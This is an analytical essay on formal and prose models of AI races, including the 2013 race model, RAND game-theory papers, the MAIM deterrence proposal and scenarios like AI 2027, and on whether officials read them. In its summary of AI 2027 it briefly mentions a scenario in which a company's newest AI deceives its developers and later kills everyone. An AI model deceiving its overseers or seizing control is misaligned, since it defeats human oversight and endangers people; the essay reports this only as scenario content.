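A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

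Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Its payoff from winning is its chance of avoiding disaster, so it gets slightly less than *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The second team therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

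*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.4 (0.2/0.5) without giving the second team a reason to compete, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.4, more than the 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) it would get by standing aside. If enmity is 1, the leader's maximum safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

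A bigger lead and less enmity both reduce the danger, but a policy can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose a government widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by hampering its rival, but the resulting resentment raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The safety level the government can maintain falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China and someone who wants better relations with China could both cite the model, and they could use it to work out what they disagree about.

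### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues reached a less obvious result about information by comparing teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A high µ means skill mostly decides the race, and a low µ means cutting corners can decide it.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 and µ = 2 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
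| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing. In the first, a team that knows nothing and cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the 50% of cases it would have won anyway. This loss cancels out the gain, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

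A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, but a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak, which is uncommon when µ is high. When everyone's capability is public, the winner also gambles whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. That happens more often, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case at high µ. At low µ and low enmity, the order of the last two cases can reverse, as it does in the second column.

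Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should sometimes keep what they know to themselves, but warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### The same argument in two sentences

The model is roughly that teams racing to build a powerful AI will cut corners on safety, and will cut more when the race is close and when they fear a rival winning. A team with a comfortable lead can be more careful.

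Those sentences omit the result about information, and readers couldn't infer it from them. They also don't define a comfortable lead, which in the model is any lead of at least *e*, or mention the effect of extra competitors. More teams usually mean more danger, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be weak.

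The assumptions matter more for policy. In the model, each added unit of safety always reduces capability by one unit, teams choose their safety level once, and a losing team can't cause a disaster. If a reckless second-place team could still release a dangerous AI, a careful leader would not be enough to prevent a disaster. Someone who had read only the prose would not know that the model excludes this case.

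However, losing the exact numbers matters little, because nobody knows how to measure the enmity between OpenAI and Google, or between the United States and China, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What officials would object to

In TRIP's 2017 survey, the main obstacles officials reported were lack of time and research that was too abstract or arrived too late. The 2013 paper is fairly quick to read because it is short and makes most of its argument in plain English, but a busy official would probably still stop reading at the first integral.

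The paper came out too early, whereas research usually reaches officials too late. It was published nine years before ChatGPT, when no government was about to decide how fast anyone could build AI. By the time officials needed its argument, the paper was old, and someone would have had to remember it and bring it to them.

Abstraction is the hardest problem to fix because capability and enmity have no units in the paper, and the answer depends on both. An editor could make the paper look less abstract by moving the algebra to an appendix, replacing "Nash equilibrium" (a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own) with a plain description, and calling the teams the United States and China, but officials would still have to guess the inputs.

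### A RAND model for policymakers

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) made most of those changes in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote the paper for policymakers while at RAND, the American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The players in their model are two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

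Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

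If the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but takes on a loss of *c* from catastrophe. When the gain is larger than the loss, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country benefits from breaking it. With the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12, so restraint can hold only if *c* is above 12.

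If the rival accelerates, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is better however terrible the catastrophe would be. Even countries that agree a race would be a disaster can therefore end up in one if each expects the other to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint depends on each country being able to verify what the other is doing.

This conclusion depends on assuming that one accelerating country creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, which seems more realistic. In the example above, if the second country's acceleration added more than 12 to the cost, that country would do better to hold back even while the first accelerated. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", which fairly describes the algebra,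 but this assumption favours racing.

The model does help clarify an existing dispute. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can rely on the other's. Under Abraham and colleagues' condition, they are right if and only if both countries think *c* is larger than the gain from accelerating.

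Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and if the countries benefit a lot from the baseline pace in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful result. The United States and China can sabotage each other in Root's models, and both do so in the simplest version. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. Officials who consult RAND on whether repeated dealings with China would help could therefore get different answers from the two papers.

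### Models that include time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment rather than once, from a full pause to a flat-out race. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

Suppose racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If the firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year. If the disaster risk is constant, both firms therefore do better by keeping pace once that risk exceeds 5% a year. But a risk above 5% is not enough to stop the race, because each firm might still gain by pulling ahead. Of racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable at intermediate levels,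 and only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their result differs from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous because their firms can respond to what they learn about each other, while the 2013 teams could not once they had made their choice. The claim that secrecy makes AI races safer would therefore be the wrong guide for a race that lasts several years and in which firms watch each other.

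*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

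The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose that speed, and the model then calculated the 69 months and the 4%. Gan is clear that the numbers describe a scenario, but a newspaper that reported "18 months or 69" would probably make both sound like forecasts.

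Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

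This paper is much closer to what officials say they want, since it evaluates a named policy and suggests what it lacks. But it came out in November, after the companies had signed. Two months is very fast for academic research, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. AI may therefore help researchers produce formal models before the decision, though an official would still need a reason to trust a model that nobody had had time to criticise.

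Researchers have also tested whether people behave as such models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants made unsafe choices partly because they feared falling behind and partly in response to their opponent's behaviour. Appetite for risk alone could not explain these choices. This fits the 2013 model's prediction that teams that know they are weak will take risks. The participants had none of the advisers, allies and budgets that a government has, so the experiment is better evidence about the basic motive than about what a president would do.

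### Following the citations

Other researchers have cited and built on the 2013 model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its equations and uses them to study a proposal for AI firms to share very large profits. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) discusses the risk of a "race to the bottom" on safety described in the 2013 model and explains the mechanism in prose.

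Think tank researchers have also cited the model. Abraham and colleagues call it "foundational" and say it examines capability, enmity and information. They object that it leaves out why players invest in AI at all, and they build a model with no enmity or safety levels. They also describe the earlier model as being about countries, although Armstrong and colleagues wrote about development teams. RAND initiated Abraham and colleagues' work and funded it from its own income and donors' gifts, so it doesn't show that any official had asked for a formal model. None of the State Department's requests to the Diplomacy Lab called for one.

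RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an issue of its newsletter "for policy people", introduced the subject with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured criminals decide whether to betray each other. An official is much more likely to read the newsletter than the report's appendix, but many officials must have known the dilemma already.

The closest thing to an official publication that cites the 2013 paper is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026, with 91 co-authors), which the British government numbered in its own series. The report cites the paper for the point that countries may face a trade-off between advancing AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't adopting similar measures. On the commercial cost of caution, the same chapter cites *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*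 and another formal model, *To regulate or not* (2019). In the 2019 model, developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly than those who ignore them.

Independent experts had full control over the content of Bengio's report, so the citation shows that scientists who advise governments know the paper, but not that anyone in government does. According to BISI's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the report has 220 pages and 1,451 references. The model appears only as one of two references for a single sentence.

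*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an article addressed to policymakers, also cites the model in a footnote to an argument in prose. The article lists secrecy among the harms of a race because secrecy makes public debate harder. This is compatible with the model, but the article gives no indication that the cited paper is known for finding that ignorance can make a race safer.

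Think tanks and expert reports cite the paper, but a few web searches for its title turn up no congressional hearing, government commission or parliamentary report that does. Such searches can easily miss a citation deep in a long transcript, or a witness who describes the model without naming it.

The race argument itself appears in documents written for officials. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) prepared *Defense in Depth*, an action plan on AI, for review by the US State Department. They argue that competition pushes the leading companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security, which is almost exactly the 2013 model's argument in prose. They spent 13 months on the plan and talked to more than 200 people in governments, companies and research groups.

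None of the 14 references in the plan's executive summary is to an AI race model. They include interviews with company executives, company blog posts, testimony to the Senate and a tweet. One is a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power, so Harris and colleagues were willing to cite mathematics. Most people would not put game theory in an executive summary, but the summary is the part that officials are most likely to read.

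In January 2023 two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, made similar arguments to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry. Computer Weekly reported in its headline that MPs had been warned of an AI "arms race to the bottom". Armstrong and colleagues, who also published at Oxford, use almost the same words. But the phrase doesn't identify a source, because people were talking about races to the bottom on taxes and labour standards long before 2013.

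In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords told the chamber that the leading AI companies were racing each other, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. The speaker thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with the speech and appealed to the authority of the head of MI5, Nobel prize winners and company chief executives, which left little need to cite a game-theoretic result.

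### How much a citation proves

Officials seldom cite the research they use, so the lack of citations by officials is only weak evidence that the 2013 model had no influence. A memo to a minister has no bibliography, and much of what security officials write is classified. Suppose that 20 officials had used the model and that each had a 2% chance of naming it in a public document (both numbers are invented). The chance that none of them would name it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The lack of citations is expected if the model had no influence and quite likely if it had a little, but it is evidence against hundreds of officials having used it.

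A citation doesn't prove that the cited work influenced a document, because authors often add references to sentences they would have written anyway. This fits Carol Weiss's category of research used to support a decision already made. One way to check for influence is to imagine the document without the reference. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* would lose the model that its analysis starts from. Bengio's sentence about countries and safety measures would read the same and be just as plausible. RAND's model would also be unchanged, although Abraham and colleagues would have had one fewer previous model to improve on.

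A government document that adopted the 2013 paper's odd result would be better evidence. It might, for example, oppose publishing companies' capabilities on the grounds that close rivals would respond by cutting safety. Abraham and colleagues, the paper's most policy-minded readers, instead want the United States and China to share information so that each can check that the other is keeping its commitments. This need not conflict with the 2013 result, because a country could show that it is keeping a promise without revealing how capable its systems are, but they don't discuss the question.

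## Prose accounts of an AI race and the officials who say they read them

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read a paper about AI. He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, a story about how a race between AI companies and between countries might end. No official of his rank seems to have said they had read a formal model of an AI race.

Two other prose accounts, *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to tell governments what an AI race means for them. An official might say they had read one of these texts, repeat its argument, or act differently because of it. Acting differently matters most for policy and is the hardest to show, because people can repeat an argument they never read and can act in line with it for other reasons.

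### The three accounts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) puts its length at 50,000 words, or 165 pages, and warns that it relies on a lot of speculation. Aschenbrenner extends past trends in computing power and algorithms and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He estimated that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years, and he expected another jump of that size.

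Aschenbrenner goes on to argue that AI will then speed up AI research, that the resulting superintelligence will decide the military balance, and that the US government will end up taking charge of the work. He wants a healthy lead over China partly because it would leave time for safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived much the same conclusion from their 2013 model, but Aschenbrenner argues for it without algebra. Each essay stands alone, so a busy official could read only the one on China.

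*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and is about 70 pages long. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, China steals one of its models, and the Americans find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them. They must then decide whether to slow down. In one ending, they race on and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and humans keep control, but a few people hold most of the power.

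In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they were trying to predict the future, not recommend anything. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on trends, war games and expert comments. Although the text is full of numbers, it is still a prose account, because readers can't change an assumption and work out how the ending would change.

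Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to try to correct a misunderstanding caused by the title. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can fall later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone who remembered only the title would have thought the forecast was more confident than it was.

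Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why they wrote a scenario. He thinks it suits a wide audience because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Abstraction was one of the officials' main complaints about academic work in 2017, and stories about AI got state legislators' attention in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* looks more like an ordinary think tank report. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In March 2025 they released a 10-page version, a 32-page version for experts, and a short article for general readers, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. In the article, they ask readers to imagine that Beijing has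 overtaken the American companies and is close to superintelligence, and they consider how the United States might respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend staying competitive with China and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. But their main proposal is for the great powers to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, by threatening to sabotage any project that tries.

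### What Vance said about *AI 2027*

*AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, reprints long extracts from Douthat's interview with Vance. While listing things that worried him, Vance added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper or the guest, but Douthat had just interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Axios' *First look* (2026) later reported as fact that Vance had read *AI 2027*.

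The claim is fairly believable. Douthat hadn't asked Vance whether he had read anything, and Vance immediately admitted that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Someone who only wanted to please the host would probably have claimed to have heard it. Vance may still have read only a summary or the first ten pages. Douthat moved on without asking what he thought of it.

Vance repeated little of the argument. He worried that cybersecurity might collapse, bank accounts might stop being safe, and AI might interfere with communications in space. His greatest concern was that teenagers would form relationships with chatbots. On the economy, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change", with truck drivers working better hours and few people losing their jobs. In *AI 2027*, machines overtake people at every kind of mental work within a few years, so if Vance took in that part, it did not persuade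 him.

Vance came closest to the scenario when Douthat asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is prisoner's dilemma reasoning. But Douthat had mentioned the arms race in his question, so the answer is weak evidence of what Vance would have raised unprompted.

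Zvi interprets Vance's answer as an opening bid, meaning that he would accept a pause if it were necessary and China joined in. Less charitable readers concluded that the scenario had failed, since its most powerful reader still thought first about losing to China. Both interpretations infer a lot from "I don't know". Vance did treat a pause as a real question, when he could easily have dismissed it.

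Nothing public suggests that Vance acted differently afterwards. Two months later the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. He has since named surveillance, theft, fraud, privacy intrusions and political censorship as risks of AI, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job*. His list, which ended with "etc.", did not mention loss of control, the main danger in *AI 2027*.

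By September 2026 Vance sounded more uneasy. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. However, he was bothered by people treating AI as a person and by certain uses of it, which continues his earlier worry about chatbots and has little to do with a race. A vice president might also press for caution in private, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that Vance read at least part of *AI 2027* and took its subject seriously.

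### Who read the other two

There is less evidence that officials read *Situational Awareness*. Zvi names Ivanka Trump as a reader. She advised her father in the White House during his first term but held no post when the essays came out. No serving official seems to have said publicly that they read them.

The same is true of *Superintelligence Strategy*, although its authors had little need to rely on officials finding it on their own. Schmidt had chaired a national commission on AI that reported to Congress in 2021, and could presumably meet most of the people he wanted to persuade. The paper's central idea doesn't appear to have caught on in government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr observes that neither the United States nor China seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and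 most reports suggest that Chinese officials see the competition as gradual.

Think tanks and AI researchers have taken it up more readily. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the computers that the others use for AI.

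### The borrowing from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore try to stop it first. They would start by covertly sabotaging its AI training runs, might go on to open cyberattacks, and would bomb its data centres as a last resort. If every country expects this response, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

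The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, which 99% of the officials surveyed in 2011 knew. An official who has never heard of a training run can understand the proposal almost at once. Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow from how the superpowers managed their standoff. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, which left both sides vulnerable and kept deterrence working. The researchers want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a shared understanding of which responses are milder and which more severe, so that a cyberattack on a data centre isn't mistaken for the start of a war.

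The two standoffs differ in ways that matter.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a state must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Come close to dominance through AI |
| When the punishment comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What makes the threat work | Weapons that survive the attack | Spies who notice in time, and the means to sabotage |
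| How obvious the offence is | Very | Unclear |

Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, states keep the peace by always being ready to strike first.

He also doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies are unlikely to know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

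His most basic objection is that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would ever face a single moment when it had to attack or lose everything. This is his most disputable argument, because the speed of AI progress in 2026 has made a sudden jump easier to imagine, and he concedes that leaders who merely expect one might behave as MAIM predicts.

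Others see more merit in the idea but add conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats threats of sabotage as a possible default between rival states, and notes that countries have often sabotaged each other's military technology. It adds that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising alternative to a race but describes how it could weaken. If better surveillance made covert sabotage impossible and AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, only missiles would remain as a threat. A dispute that might otherwise have set one side's training back a few weeks could then lead directly to war.

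Other critics have reached blunter conclusions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists a piece by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

### Formal models that came afterwards

Several formal models have since taken up parts of the same problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows in a few lines why nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to an AGI race. Suppose a country considers a nuclear first strike that costs *I* to carry out. With probability π it destroys the enemy's weapons and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. If waiting is safe and worth about 0, striking is worthwhile only when

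π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With the invented values *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and π = 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and π falls to 0.1, that threshold rises to 9,100. More destructive weapons also raise it, which is why mutual assured destruction could keep the peace.

In the AGI race, a country that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival builds AGI and fails to control it. In a simplified version where both countries have the same chance of success, racing is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and letting the rival go ahead is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term appears in both and cancels out, so fear of a shared disaster doesn't deter a country that expects its rival to race anyway. Racing is worthwhile whenever *V* > *I*/π. With the same numbers, the prize only has to be worth more than 20,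 however large *D* is.

MAIM can be understood as an attempt to restore a punishment that falls only on the country that races. Whether it would work depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. If a country gains *G* from a successful bid for superintelligence and loses *L* from a sabotaged one, and rivals sabotage the bid in time with probability *p*, the threat deters only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, so *p* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *L* = 50, sabotage must succeed more than two-thirds of the time if *G* is 100, and more than 95% of the time if *G* is 1,000.

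Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A greater prize gives a country a stronger motive to sabotage a rival, but it also requires the sabotage to be more reliable. Mazarr's doubts about spies and targets are doubts about *p*, so they weaken the case for MAIM most in the situation it is meant for.

In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to stop countries from racing, so that nobody has to carry it out. In Root's simplest model, both countries sabotage each other, even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. This model could give an official a more worrying picture of the proposal than the original paper does.

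*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how a leading state could avoid a preventive attack. If one state is on course to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rival may attack first for fear of how that advantage would be used. The leading state wants to show that it won't use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, but a promise alone is useless because a state planning domination would make it too. The paper therefore examines four kinds of costly signal, including tying one's hands (arranging to face a penalty for breaking the promise) and sunk costs (accepting a loss immediately). Such a signal helps if it is worth sending for a restrained state but not for an aggressive one.

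The prose account of MAIM came before the mathematical models of the problem, which is the reverse of trickle-down. The models therefore can't have been the source of the proposal, but they could still improve the advice officials get by showing which assumptions the proposal needs.

### Race arguments in official documents

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Five months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted a government project and used the same comparison. The recommendation is too generic to identify a source, though the timing is consistent with commissioners having read him. People have proposed Manhattan Projects for many other goals, including curing cancer and developing clean energy.

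The history that the commission relied on is less reassuring than the phrase suggests. American leaders built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first, but the German programme never came close. This precedent suggests that the United States could also misjudge how fast China is progressing. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the proposal for a different reason, which is that they think rivals would act against an open American bid for lasting dominance.

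The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also argues from history, comparing AI to the space race, which the United States won. According to NTD, the introduction presents winning as the key to advances in science and technology. The comparison makes victory sound desirable without showing that AI is the same kind of contest. Coming second to the Moon did the Soviet Union little lasting harm, and a failed Moon landing could not have endangered the world. The space race did involve cutting corners, since both countries lost crews in 1967 in accidents that people have partly blamed on haste.

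The bluntest statement is the Pentagon's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He writes that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

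Hegseth probably uses "alignment" as AI researchers do, to mean making a system's goals match what people want. But he doesn't define it, and the sentence is in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, where the word could also mean agreement between offices.

In the orders that follow, Hegseth calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

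In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a country should accelerate if the gain from doing so exceeds the added harm from catastrophe. Hegseth asserts that the gain is larger, but he estimates neither quantity and cites no research. The documents he mentions are all from the government, namely an executive order, the AI Action Plan, a spending law and a 2021 memorandum on data. The nearest he comes to outside evidence is a remark that America's AI companies show how well small competing teams work. One of the projects he announces, for AI-driven simulations, is called Ender's Foundry, apparently after *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who fights a real war while believing it is a simulation.

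Without references, a reader can't check the central claim. People in the department may still have read research, because military orders seldom include the sources of their ideas. Hegseth also describes a race to adopt AI, while the formal models and all three prose accounts are mostly about a race to build it. A race to adopt has no finish line, and a force that falls a month behind can catch up the next month. If being second does less harm, there is less reason to accept extra risk, and Hegseth doesn't address this in the memorandum.

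### Did officials already believe it?

The simplest explanation for the race language is that officials already wanted to beat China and liked texts that agreed with them. Considerable evidence supports this. Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Congress in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI, so he was helping to write official race language four years before he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*. In June 2025 Mark Beall, a co-author of the action plan *Defense in Depth*, told a House committee on China that its members were probably "numb" to headlines about an AI race. Beall (2025) was grateful for the headlines but wanted members to understand that the commercial race was only the first of two the country was in.

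Vance was also warning about AI and America's rivals before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, he warned other countries against working with America's adversaries (Tri States Public Radio, 2025). In March he told a technology industry audience that China would obviously use AI to undermine its rivals, according to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*. His interest in China isn't mainly about AI. In statements collected by ChinaTalk, he argues that military power depends on industry and that Western energy policy has helped China. He also calls dominance in AI critical to military defence in Blaze Media's *Full pedal to the metal*.

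A better test is to look at where the three texts disagree with official policy. Aschenbrenner wants much tighter security at AI companies and expects the government to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a bid for dominance invites sabotage. In *AI 2027*, continuing the race leads to human extinction. If the texts had changed officials' minds, some of these unwelcome points should have appeared in policy. The administration's documents instead contain what all three texts and officials already agreed on, that the United States and China are competing over AI and that the result matters enormously. The Action Plan leaves AI development to private companies, and Hegseth treats caution as the greater danger.

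Weiss and Bucuvalas would have expected this, since research can pass the truth test by agreeing with what an official already knows. It also limits what anyone can conclude from the success of *Situational Awareness* or any other text about beating China, because a popular text that repeats what officials already believe may give them better phrases and more confidence without changing any of their decisions.

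Vance is a partial exception, because he read a scenario, *AI 2027*, that challenged his position. In Paris he had asked Europeans to approach AI with "optimism rather than trepidation", but in May, a few weeks after the scenario appeared, he told Douthat that he was worried. *AI 2027* may have caused the change, or he may have spoken differently because the setting was different. In Paris he was lecturing foreign governments about regulating American companies, while in Rome he was talking at length to a fellow Catholic on a day when he had discussed AI with the Pope.
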